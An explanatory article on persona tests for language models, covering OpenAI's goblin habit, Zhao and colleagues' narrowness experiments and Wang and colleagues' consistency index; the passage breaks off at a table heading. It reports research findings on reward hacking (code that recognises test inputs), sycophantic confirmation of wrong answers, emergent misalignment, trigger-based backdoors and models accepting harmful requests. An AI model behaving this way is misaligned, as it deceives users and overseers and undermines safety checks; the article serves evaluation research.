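# Testing AI agents across personas and instances: is a learned behaviour robust or tied to its context?

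## What a persona test asks and the terms it uses

A persona test measures whether a behaviour that a language model learned in one role also appears when the model plays another. Companies train a model under a handful of instructions, and other people then run it under their own, perhaps as a tutor or a sales agent. A behaviour trained for one role may be missing in another, or may appear in roles where nobody wanted it. The tester keeps the model unchanged, varies the character in its instructions or the kind of person it deals with, and counts how often the behaviour occurs.

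OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published in April, describes one such investigation, into how the company's models came to compare things to goblins. The habit became noticeable in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Users collected examples, and Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reprinted one that called ovens "filthy little goblins".

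The company found a pattern some months later, with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option instructed the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

Those figures alone could simply mean that the model follows an instruction to use playful language and stops mentioning goblins when the instruction is removed. So OpenAI looked at the training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring rule called the reward rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin"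 than to answers to the same problem without them. That explains the goblins under Nerdy but not the other third of the mentions, because the reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present.

OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared over the course of training, in samples with the Nerdy prompt and in samples without it. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. From this, OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy to the rest of the model.

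The word "relative" matters here because equal relative increases can be very different in absolute terms. Suppose creature words go from 2% to 8% of Nerdy answers and from 0.025% to 0.1% of all the others. Both rates have quadrupled, but the gap between them has widened from about 2 percentage points to about 8. The fourfold rise in the other answers is clear evidence that the Nerdy reward affected the rest of the model, but far fewer ordinary users would meet a goblin, and OpenAI published no absolute rates for this check from which to work out how many. The company also doesn't describe a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so something else in the same training could in principle have raised both rates. The reward audit still makes the Nerdy reward the most likely cause. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled version of the experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*.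 They taught small open models to mention goblins under 15 different system prompts, using a separate model for each prompt. The habit spread widely from some prompts but stayed largely where it was taught for others.

The goblin habit could also spread beyond the Nerdy personality through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are example answers for the model to imitate, and companies often take these from their own models' output. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had retired Nerdy, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. As a stopgap, the company instructed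 Codex, its coding tool, never to talk about such animals unless the user's question plainly calls for them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction in full. Comparing answers with and without the Nerdy prompt would detect goblins that arrived by either route, but could not show which route was responsible.

### The terms

A persona, which OpenAI calls a personality, is a character or role that someone describes to a language model to shape how it acts. The description is usually in the system prompt, text that the developer places before the conversation and that users normally do not see. It can be as short as "You are a helpful assistant." In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) wrote personality descriptions of about 80 words and gave them to models playing text-based investigation games. One described a character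 who reads everything carefully, and another described a character who would rather ask people.

The models in those games were agents, because at each turn they had to take an action, such as reading a document, questioning a character or running a test, while a plain chatbot only has to answer. An agent persona is the persona given to the agent under test. In many tests, another language model plays the customer or patient whom the agent serves, and the character given to that model is the user persona. A claim that an agent "behaved the same under ten personas" can therefore mean that the agent was given ten personas or that it served ten kinds of customer, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

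A user persona is of little use unless it guides what the simulated person does. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests this by placing a single trait in a profile full of background detail and giving the model an everyday task that never mentions the trait. It then scores whether the model's decisions followed the trait or went against it.

When nobody specifies a persona, a model shows its default persona, the helpful AI Assistant. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training, on a very large body of text, gives a model the ability to play many characters, and the later stages, known together as post-training, teach it to play the Assistant in particular. Researchers elicit the default persona in different ways. Lu and colleagues used four bland prompts, including "Respond as yourself", and also ran the model with no system prompt, while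 Zhao and colleagues only left the system message out. Lu and colleagues also found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or ones that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, often moved it away from the Assistant, and they concluded that post-training ties models to that persona only loosely.

The target behaviour is the learned skill, habit or fault that the test is about, which in the goblin case is the talk about creatures. The training persona is the persona the model has while it learns that behaviour. In the goblin case it was Nerdy. When developers train with no system prompt, it is the default persona.

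A word search can count mentions of goblins, but detecting most target behaviours requires reading the answers. Since a test can produce many thousands of them, researchers usually use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score another model's output. Lu and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4.1-mini to sort answers by whether the model had taken on a role fully, partly or not at all.

"Instance" is the term most likely to mislead, because it has three meanings in this literature. The first is another trained copy of an agent, produced by repeating the training. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained eight models on the same dataset of number sequences and reported results for all of them. The second is another running agent that receives a strategy from the agent that worked it out, for example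 as written notes, with no training of its own. The third is another case of the same task. Wang and colleagues put every persona through seven scenarios, three times each, in three games and on three models, for a total of 1,890 sessions. These sessions cover many cases but only three trained models, so they don't show whether a second training run of any of those models would have produced one that plays the same way.

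### Four outcomes

A persona test measures how widely a behaviour appears across personas. Whether a wide spread is good or bad depends on whether anyone wanted the behaviour.

Training has worked when a wanted behaviour carries over to other personas. A model should still refuse to help with dangerous requests when its persona changes. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users on a help page that changing the personality does not change the safety rules. That describes what the company intends, and a persona test would check whether the model behaves that way.

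Wanted behaviour can also fail to carry over from one persona to another. Zhao and colleagues gave harmful requests to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which accepted none of them without a system prompt. With a system prompt instructing it to accept such requests, it accepted 76.1%. This is a severe test because the prompt explicitly instructs the model to behave badly, and the model still refused some requests. But a developer who tested refusals only under the default persona would have reported a perfect score.

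The goblins are a fairly harmless example of an unwanted behaviour that spread, but the same experiment on Qwen3-4B includes a more harmful one. The researchers fine-tuned the model, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. When they added a system prompt that explicitly told it to refuse, the rate fell to 26.2%, compared with 0% for the original model under the same prompt, so a developer cannot count on a well-worded instruction to undo what training did.

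The remaining case is unwanted behaviour that is tied to one context. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can produce models that misbehave only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a specific word. In theory this is the mildest kind of fault, since most users will never encounter it. It is also the hardest to find, because a tester who doesn't happen to use the trigger will see no misbehaviour.

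How widely a behaviour appears across personas is therefore a separate question from whether it is desirable, and a single number can measure only the first. One such measure is narrowness, the rate of the behaviour under the training persona minus its mean rate under the others. After successful training, a value near zero means the behaviour appears about as often, on average, under the other personas. That is good if the behaviour is wanted, as with refusals, but bad if it is an unwanted habit such as mentioning goblins.

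Some behaviours should stay within one persona. The Nerdy persona was meant to be playful, so playfulness limited to that persona would have been working as intended. OpenAI defines a personality as style and tone, and says it need not carry over to everything ChatGPT writes, even for the same user. A résumé or a piece of code should follow the user's instructions and the context, whatever the personality. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar division in two characters that ran on the same model. When asked how to give honest feedback on a friend's weak novel, they had clearly different voices, but their advice converged. When asked about a coworker who keeps taking credit for the user's work, both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested nearly identical wording.

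Manner and substance are not always so easy to separate. In the same study, the characters were asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3. One of them, an advanced physics student, volunteered that computers using floating-point arithmetic give a slightly different answer; none of the others mentioned this unprompted. The persona may have been working as intended, or the other characters may have given worse answers. A test can detect the difference, but someone has to decide beforehand whether it counts as a fault, because it is much harder to decide honestly after seeing the results.

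### Two meanings of "persona generalisation"

Researchers use "persona generalisation", or a similar phrase, for two different things. One is a behaviour carrying over from one persona prompt to another, as happened with the goblins. Zhao and colleagues call this contextual generalisation. The other is a model's predictions carrying over to people who were not in its training data. *PerceptUI* (2026), which describes a system that predicts how people will judge a screen's design, calls this generalisation to unseen user personas, where the personas are survey participants. Accuracy fell for every method it compared, and fell most when the questions were also new.

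The other is a trait carrying over from one subject to another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a few words can describe, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". They fine-tune a model on, say, bad medical advice, then ask it about home repairs and use an LLM judge to measure the share of unsafe answers. If the fine-tuning has made the model unsafe on a subject that was missing from the training data, the persona has generalised. The questions don't ask the model to play a part. The persona in this paper is the target behaviour and the topic varies, whereas in the goblin case the persona itself varies. The paper's results are therefore about transfer between topics, such as medicine and home repairs, and not between system prompts.

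Their main finding is that the two rates move together. They applied a probit transform to each rate, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and plotted the rate of unsafe home-repair advice against the rate of unsafe medical advice for five models under many training settings. The points fell close to a straight line (R² = 0.97), so one rate gives a good estimate of the other. For models not used to fit the lines, the median R² dropped to 0.67 for unsafe advice but stayed at 0.94 for sycophancy. These experiments did not test whether a similar line connects the rates under two different system prompts.

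The best-known example of a trait spreading across subjects is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, such as for a class. So the context in which a model learns a fault can change how widely the fault spreads across subjects as well as across personas.

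"Persona" has another meaning in explanations of emergent misalignment. The subtitle of OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) attributes the effect to a "misaligned persona feature", and Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, explain that such features are directions in a model's internal activity. Researchers look for this kind of persona inside the model and strengthen or weaken it there, rather than writing it into a prompt.

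Other studies test how well the effect of a persona prompt holds up when conditions change. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) examines whether an effect measured on one model, or with one wording of the prompt, carries over to other models or wordings. Wang and colleagues kept the persona and changed the story around the task, from a disease outbreak to an IT fault to a theft. A classifier trained to recognise their ten personas from the agents' actions in one story identified the right persona in a different story 10.4% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. Both studies concern how a persona affects a model, not whether training under one persona also changes behaviour under the others.

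A single case can cross several of these boundaries at once. GPT-5.5 in Codex was working on code, without the Nerdy prompt, and still talked about goblins. Both the persona and the subject had changed since the habit was rewarded in training, so this observation alone cannot show whether the habit would have survived a change in only the persona or only the subject.

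## Choosing what to change and what to hold fixed

A tester can credit a difference in behaviour to the persona only if nothing else changed along with it. Suppose a company has trained a coding agent, under its default persona, to run a project's tests before it reports that a job is finished. Customers will give the agent personas of their own, and the company wants to know whether the habit will survive. It could design the test in six steps:

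1. Define the target behaviour as an action that appears in the logs. In each run, the agent either ran the tests before its final message or it didn't.
2. Choose one factor to vary. Here it is the agent persona. In another test it could be the user persona, the partner the agent works with or the story around the task.
3. Hold the rest fixed, with the same jobs, tools, time limits and user messages for every persona.
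4. Write the personas, and keep some of them out of training and tuning altogether.
5. Run the untrained model under every persona, to find out how often it would have run the tests anyway.
6. Check that each persona changes the agent's conduct at all, which experimenters call a manipulation check.

The company should choose which behaviour to test before it writes any personas, because a persona that works well for testing one behaviour can be useless for testing another. For example, "a careful engineer who checks everything twice" is a suitable persona for checking whether the agent stays polite, but not for checking whether it runs the tests, because the description almost instructs it to run them.

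### Defining the behaviour as an action

A coding agent can claim to have verified its changes without running anything, so the company should count test runs and ignore the claims. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) similarly separates what models say from what they do in economic games. An LLM judge rated how strongly each answer expressed a trait on a scale from 0 to 100, and a separate step extracted the decision, such as how many dollars the model shared or whether it cooperated. Asking a model to describe itself is also no substitute for measuring its behaviour. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), which tests personas in simulated clinical teams, cites several studies that found models' self-reported traits did not match their behaviour.

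### Holding the rest fixed

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) lists four routine controls: no memory between calls, a single question and answer per trial, a fresh session each time, and a check that the system prompt is empty. Persona testers can use most of these, replacing the last with a check that the system prompt contains only the intended persona.

Agents need more than one turn, though, and the runs diverge after the first. If a chatty persona asks the user a question and a terse one doesn't, the rest of their conversations will differ. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares answers with and without a persona, and acknowledges that its later turns compare whole conversations, so they can't isolate the persona's effect on any one reply. Whole conversations are worth measuring because they are what customers will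 get. To isolate the persona's effect on one decision, the tester can also replay the same recorded history under each persona, up to the point where the agent has to decide.

When a language model plays the user, changing the agent can also change the user. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two health-coaching agents that each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. If one coach is more technical, the model playing the man may infer that he is a serious athlete, while the other coach gets a less active man. If the men then report different levels of satisfaction, it may be because the men differ rather than because the coaches do.

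To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something the agent could not have changed, such as his race. They call the answer a negative control outcome and compare its distribution under the two agents using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares giving each answer. If 50% of the men answer yes to a yes-or-no question after meeting one coach and 70% do after meeting the other, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. For a negative control outcome, the distance should be close to zero, though not exactly zero in a small sample. They found this drift in several major model families. Adding the attributes that mattered for the experiment to the user's description reduced it substantially, but adding less relevant details did not reliably help and sometimes made it worse.

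### Three games with the same structure

The task is harder to hold fixed than the session or the user. Wang and colleagues give the best example of how to do it in *The Story Shapes the Agent* (July 2026), where they had to separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the story. They trained nothing, so the study doesn't test a learned behaviour.

Wang and colleagues use three games, in which the agent plays a student investigating a disease outbreak, a support engineer tracing an IT fault or a detective looking for a stolen diamond. The games are almost identical apart from their stories. The researchers call this structural isomorphism, meaning that the decisions have the same structure. Each game has four stages in the same order, six locations, seven scenarios and the same four kinds of action: reading a document, talking to a character, running a test and moving. The agent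 can use each source only once per stage. Between stages, the game clears the agent's context apart from its last answer, so that an early advantage can't build up. The game also labels every option by type, so nobody has to classify the agent's choices afterwards.

Every persona played every game on every model across the 1,890 sessions, so the researchers could compare how much of the variation in behaviour was associated with the story and how much with the persona. For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the persona did. On Llama-3.1-70B, for example, reading made up 21% of actions in the disease game and 52% in the IT game, while talking fell from 39% to 8%. The one exception was how often that model moved between locations, which the persona explained slightly better than the story did.

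The agents' success rates mostly suggest that their habits were not sensible adaptations to each problem. Agents that read more in the IT game did tend to succeed more often, but GPT-4o agents that talked more in the disease game tended to fail, as did GPT-OSS-120B agents that ran more tests in the theft game. The names of the actions don't explain the habits either. In a small follow-up on GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues replaced words like "read" and "talk" with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA, and the habits did not weaken.

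If the company tested the coding agent with one persona on database jobs and another on website jobs, it could easily mistake a difference between the jobs for a difference between the personas. Giving every persona the same jobs prevents this. If those jobs are of several kinds, as Wang and colleagues' were, the company can also see whether the persona's effect depends on the kind of job.

The games are not perfectly matched, since the IT game has five characters to talk to and the others have seven, but that difference is too small to account for a fall from 39% to 8%. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B date from 2024 and GPT-OSS-120B from 2025, so the ratio of 5 to 31 may not hold for current agents, although the design doesn't depend on the models.

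### The Behavioral Consistency Index

Wang and colleagues also needed to measure whether a persona makes an agent stand out in the same way in every game. Their Behavioral Consistency Index (BCI) uses 16 features of each agent's play, such as the share of its actions spent talking or the number of turns it took per stage. It first expresses each feature relative to the game:

z = (the persona's average − the game's average) / the game's standard deviation

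Suppose agents in the disease game spend 39% of their actions talking on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and agents in the IT game spend 8%, with a standard deviation of 4. A persona that spends 49% of its actions talking in the disease game and 12% in the IT game scores z = +1 in both, so it is equally talkative relative to the average agent in each game.

Each persona now has a profile of 16 z-scores per game. The index is the average of the correlations between the three pairs of profiles:

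BCI = (r(disease, IT) + r(disease, theft) + r(IT, theft)) / 3

Here is an invented example with three features instead of 16.

| Game | Reading | Talking | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| IT | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Theft | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The disease and IT profiles are identical, so their correlation is 1. Each has a correlation of 0.5 with the theft profile, so the BCI is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67. If the persona had read more and talked less than average in the theft game (+1, −1, 0), the correlations would have been 1, −1 and −1, and the BCI would have been −0.33.

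A correlation compares the shape of two profiles and is unaffected by their size. It can still be 1 when a persona makes an agent slightly more talkative in one game and much more talkative in another, so a tester should report the rates as well.

Profiles can also match by chance. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the persona labels 1,000 times, 5% of the scores were above +0.33. None of the ten personas scored above that on GPT-4o. A persona that is consistent on one model may also not be consistent on another. The most consistent persona overall, a collaborative character who prefers to learn through conversation, scored +0.80 on Llama-3.1-70B but +0.29 on GPT-OSS-120B and +0.22 on GPT-4o. A confident, decisive persona scored +0.73 on Llama and −0.15 on GPT-OSS.

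The BCI is more informative than the accuracy of the study's persona classifier, which at 10.4% barely beat guessing when the story changed. In four of the six pairings of training game and test game, the classifier labelled between 71% and 97% of all runs collaborative. A classifier trained on the IT game, where agents hardly talk, will probably mistake almost any agent in the disease game for a talkative one. Its low accuracy therefore partly reflects the general difference between the games, which the BCI removes. With only the five most consistent personas, accuracy rose to 21.0%, which is above the 13.1% average for random sets of five but only one percentage point above the 20% expected from guessing.

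### Behavioural anchors

Wang and colleagues suggest that some personas were more consistent than others because they had more "behavioural anchors", which are features on which a persona differs from the average in the same direction in every game, by at least 0.3 standard deviations. On Llama, the collaborative persona had six anchors, and a persona described as interested in the big picture had none. Across all 30 combinations of model and persona, the number of anchors predicted the BCI well (R² = 0.65). But both measures are calculated from the same z-scores, so some correlation was inevitable.

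The researchers' better evidence comes from an experiment on GPT-4o, in which they rewrote the collaborative persona to remove words that matched an available action. They replaced "conversation and discussion" with "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", and the BCI fell from +0.22 to +0.01.

The percentage makes the result sound stronger than it is. The original score was already below the +0.33 that shuffled labels can reach, and nearly all of the drop came from one pair of games, IT and theft. Resampling the sessions showed that the drop was plausibly between 0.04 and 0.38, so there probably was an effect, but it could have been small. The rewrite also turned plain English into jargon, so a plain rewrite without action words would have been a cleaner comparison. The score of a second persona, which likes to consult every source, fell from +0.86 to +0.37 after a similar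 rewrite. But that persona had scored about zero on GPT-4o in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

A persona may carry over better when its description names something the agent can do. Counting action words in the prompt is not enough to find such personas, so a tester also has to look at the behaviour. For example, the prompt for a persona that skims and trusts its first impressions contains no action words by the researchers' count, yet that persona had the second-highest BCI.

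### Descriptions, instructions and paraphrases

Wang and colleagues deliberately described personalities instead of giving instructions such as "always read before talking", because instructions would make transfer trivial. If an agent is told to read first and does so in every game, it is only following its prompt.

When GPT-4o agents were told to devote at least 60% of their actions to one type, the share of that type rose in eight of nine combinations of instruction and game. But how far the agents complied still depended on the game's story, and the share of the requested type varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between games.

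If a persona asks the coding agent for tests or forbids them, the result will show how well the agent obeys the prompt rather than whether it has a trained habit of writing tests, which is what the company wants to know. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with harmful requests showed that an instruction in the system prompt can have a very large effect. The company should still run such personas, because a customer may well write one, but it should leave them out of its average or report them separately.

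The line between a description and an instruction isn't always clear. The collaborative persona's description came with a reminder at each stage to "start with conversations to get oriented", which is effectively an instruction to talk in a test of how much agents talk. One safeguard is to ask somebody who hasn't seen the results whether each persona calls for the target behaviour, forbids it or leaves it open.

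The remaining personas should differ in more than one respect, since ten kinds of cheerful assistant would test little more than one. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) used personas from four categories: happiness, occupation, personality and political stance. Five open models expressed some of these personas more reliably than others. On Llama-3.3 70B, the inconsistency of the answers, on a scale from 0 (always the same) to 1 (evenly spread), was 0.07 for happy and sad personas but 0.40 for political ones. The models also had trouble playing antagonistic or careless characters. So a company checking whether a careless persona makes its agent skip the tests may find that the agent never becomes careless.

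Reusens and colleagues also found that a persona in one category affects traits in another, partly through stereotypes. An "economist" persona may change how outgoing the model seems as well as its occupation. If the habit disappears under that persona, the company would need to test other personas to find out which part of it was responsible.

At least one persona should appear in several wordings with the same meaning, because wording alone can change behaviour greatly. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reworded prompts that gave agents freedom or no goal. One model probed its boundaries in 2.7 to 3.7 turns per run under the original prompts, but in only 0.0 to 0.1 under the reworded ones. A tester who used only one wording could have confidently reported either result. Other habits persisted through every rewording. For example, Qwen2.5-7B kept rereading documents without writing any files.

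The effect of wording varies between studies. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) reworded a native-speaker persona and found that the main effects kept their direction but changed in size and sometimes in statistical significance. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), the distances between personas in the internal representations of two Qwen models hardly changed when the wording did, though the models' behaviour could still differ.

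Paraphrases also show how much behaviour varies with wording alone, which gives a noise level for judging other changes. *Framing Matters* (2026) tested three small models on decisions between two options, and simple paraphrases reversed between 18.0% and 21.5% of them. Retelling the situation in value-laden terms reversed up to 36.4%. Without the paraphrases, the whole 36.4% would have looked like an effect of values. Likewise, if the coding agent's test rate varies by 15 points between five wordings of one persona, a 15-point difference between two personas means little.

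### Keeping some personas back

A behaviour can look general because developers have tested it only under personas they had already used. If they train an agent under ten personas and then test it under the same ten, a good result might mean only that the agent has learned the behaviour for those ten. Even if they train it under only the default persona, they may reword the other personas or adjust the LLM judge after seeing early results, and the test then favours the personas they tuned on.

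In *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (May 2026), for example, Hong trained small neural networks to control game characters. A language model converted each character's written persona into a list of numbers, which the network received along with the state of the game. Hong tested whether the persona showed in the character's behaviour by having a program rank the personas that might have produced the record of its actions. Top-1 accuracy is the share of records for which the program ranked the right persona first.

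Hong trained on ten personas and held out two, in three games from the Melting Pot benchmark. Top-1 accuracy on the ten training personas was between 56% and 69%, depending on the game, where guessing gives 10%. On the two held-out personas, "fast mover" and "spinner", it was 0.000 in all 11 runs. Averaging over all twelve personas hid this failure, because the combined accuracy was still between 29% and 41%, against 8.3% for guessing.

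Two personas are too few to show how often new personas fail, and Hong's results were better in a simpler grid world with 300 personas, which combined 15 personality types with 20 occupations. Hong held out four whole occupations, or 60 personas, and the program identified 17% to 28% of their records correctly, compared with 1.7% by guessing. Each of those personas paired a new occupation with a personality type from the network's training data, while "fast mover" and "spinner" were entirely new. Which way of feeding in the persona worked best also depended on whether the occupation or the personality type was new. Testers who report results on "held-out" personas should therefore state what was new about them.

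These networks are far simpler than a language model, and expressing the persona was the skill they were learning. So Hong's figures don't predict how a language model's habits will hold up under held-out personas, but they are a reason to report results for those personas separately.

How the tester divides the personas also matters, because a random split can put similar personas on both sides, such as "a patient maths tutor" in training and "a patient physics tutor" in the test. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) divided its personas 70/10/20, with no identity in more than one part, which guards against exact repeats. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) went further with datasets that didn't identify their personas by grouping similar descriptions into clusters and keeping each cluster in one part. It also set aside a calibration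 portion for choosing thresholds and adjusting the judge, so that the test set wasn't used for either.

A tester can check afterwards for remaining near-duplicates. *PersonaForge* (2026) scored the similarity between its training records and its test questions, removed two training records that were too similar, and confirmed that no remaining pair scored above 0.80. The same check would work on persona descriptions. A tester can also ask outsiders for personas. Hong tested the grid-world network, which had trained only on Korean descriptions, on 50 English ones, many adapted from characters in commercial games. For 22 of the 50, at least two of the character's three most frequent actions matched what the description called for.

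### Running the untrained model

Personas differ in how often they show a behaviour before training, so the company needs each persona's rate from both before and after training, measured on the same jobs with the same settings. Suppose the trained coding agent runs the tests in 95% of jobs as a careful engineer and in 60% as a laid-back surfer. If the untrained model already ran them in 90% of jobs as the engineer and 5% as the surfer, training added 5 percentage points for the engineer and 55 for the surfer. Someone who saw only the trained rates might conclude that the habit had carried over better to the engineer.

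The test also needs runs with no persona and runs with a persona that should make no difference. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models personas consisting only of a name or a favourite colour, then tested them on 27 knowledge and reasoning tasks. With the worst name or colour in each set, some models' accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. A typical name or colour did less harm, and the models are now old. But if "Your favorite color is green" can lower a score, a drop under the surfer persona may have little to do with surfing. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found that several earlier studies of persona prompts had no runs without a persona, which made it difficult to isolate the personas' effects.

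### Checking that the persona worked

If a persona has no effect on the agent, a habit that persists under that persona is no evidence of robustness. Personas can have little effect on newer models too. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), telling models to act as human participants mostly made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice of goals was one of the few exceptions.

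The check should look at what the agent does. Wang and colleagues' personas passed such a check within each game, where a classifier picked the right persona out of ten 31.9% of the time. A good task score can't replace this check. When Hong removed the part of the training that tied a character's actions to its persona, the average reward in the grid world rose from 104 to 118, but the accuracy of identifying held-out personas fell from 17.0% to chance.

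A thorough check also looks for changes that the persona should not have caused. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pair a choice that the persona should affect with one it shouldn't. A simulated user who likes risk should prefer a sales region with variable sales to a stable one, but liking risk shouldn't affect which colour of phone case the user picks. In all 13 models they tested, changing the user's attitude to risk also shifted unrelated choices.

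Ren and colleagues then told five open models that the user had no preference in the unrelated matter. The choice still shifted noticeably in 37.7% to 76.3% of test cases, depending on the model. When asked, the models correctly reported that the user had no preference, so a check that relied on asking would have missed the problem. Stating a definite preference, such as a liking for muted colours, almost eliminated the shift, but it also weakened the intended effect on risk in some models.

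The company could apply the same idea to a terse persona. It would confirm that the agent's messages become shorter, then check something that terseness shouldn't affect, such as how many files the agent opens before it edits one. If that number also falls, the persona has made the agent do less of everything, and a drop in test runs may not be specific to the trained habit.

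## Training under one persona and measuring under all of them

Testing one trained agent under many personas shows how far a learned behaviour spreads from its training persona, but not whether it would spread as far from a different one. A tester can find out by training a separate copy of the model under each persona and testing every copy under all of them. The results form a grid with a row for each training persona and a column for each test persona. The diagonal cells give the rate of the behaviour under the persona where the model learned it, and the other cells in each row give its rate under the other personas. One more row gives the untrained model's rates.

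Each added row requires another training run, while an added column requires only more test runs. The company has already trained its coding agent under the default persona, so it can fill in that row and see whether the agent still habitually runs the tests under its customers' personas. It needs the other rows only if it is still choosing a persona to train under.

### Narrowness in 120 fine-tuned models

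Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiment was part of a larger one, published in October 2026, that filled in eight such grids, one for each combination of four behaviours and two models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B). They trained each behaviour into each model under 15 different prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. One of the prompts was "You are a helpful assistant." Others asked the model to be a secretary, a merchant, an angel or an amnesiac, and one was a string of random text.

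For each behaviour, all the copies learned from the same examples, so only the prompt differed between rows. The goblin examples paired ordinary requests with answers that mentioned a goblin. In the sycophancy examples, a user correctly worked out a greatest common divisor, and the assistant praised the work and confirmed the answer. In the test, the user's answer was wrong, and the researchers counted how often the model confirmed it anyway. In the reward hacking examples, the assistant satisfied the stated check without doing the task, for instance by writing a function that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The concise reasoning examples were short solutions to maths problems.

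The researchers then calculated a narrowness score for each model. If B(s) is the rate of the behaviour under prompt s, t is the training prompt and s₁ to sₙ are the other prompts, then

narrowness = B(t) − [B(s₁) + B(s₂) + … + B(sₙ)] / n

The average excludes any prompt that explicitly requests the behaviour, such as "Keep your reasoning short and concise" for concise reasoning. Narrowness for concise reasoning is the percentage by which the reasoning is shorter under the training prompt than under the others, so it isn't comparable with narrowness for the other three behaviours, which is measured in percentage points.

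The training prompt strongly affected how widely a behaviour spread. The table's rows for "three other prompts" are averages from a later experiment in the same paper.

| Behaviour | Training prompt | Rate under training prompt | Mean rate under others | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins (Qwen) | Helpful assistant | 56.0% | 39.4% | 16.6 |
| Goblins (Llama) | Helpful assistant | 60.1% | 50.5% | 9.6 |
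| Goblins | Three other prompts | 63.8% | 0.4% | 63.4 |
| Reward hacking (Qwen) | Helpful assistant | 69.0% | 69.5% | −0.5 |
| Reward hacking (Llama) | Helpful assistant | 87.9% | 87.1% | 0.8 |
| Reward hacking | Three other prompts | 78.0% | 27.0% | 51.0 |
| Sycophancy | Three other prompts | 67.1% | 46.1% | 21.0 |

Models that learned the goblin habit under the helpful-assistant prompt mentioned goblins in 39% to 51% of their answers under other prompts, but models that learned it under the three other prompts almost never did. How far the habit spread depended on the prompt used in training, so it makes little sense to call the habit itself narrow or broad.

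Narrowness also depends on the behaviour. When the training prompt was OpenAI's sentence about a nerdy, playful and wise mentor, narrowness was 61.9 points for goblins, 26.0 for sycophancy and 18.5 for reward hacking. The goblin habit was mostly limited to the training persona, although OpenAI saw it spread from Nerdy to the rest of its model. These results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI's model learned the habit from a reward rather than from examples, and OpenAI reported only the relative increase.

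A behaviour trained under an unusual prompt can still appear under other prompts. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give risky financial advice under the prompt "The session number is 849172." They then asked it general questions unrelated to finance. It gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time under that prompt and 48.8% under five others. When the training prompt described a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy, the rates were 67.0% under the training prompt and 27.7% under other prompts.

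Each of the 120 models comes from a single training run, so some of the difference between two rows could be chance. Chance probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as 0.4% against 39%, but a difference of a few points in narrowness means little.

### Prompts that forbid the behaviour

The harshest column in a grid tests the model under a prompt that forbids the behaviour it has learned. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with harmful requests includes such a prompt, and its results fit in a grid with two rows and three columns. The safety prompt told the model to answer each request with a single word, REFUSE if the request would help someone do harm and ACCEPT if not. The malicious prompt told it to reply ACCEPT every time.

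| Harmful requests accepted | No system prompt | Safety prompt | Malicious prompt |
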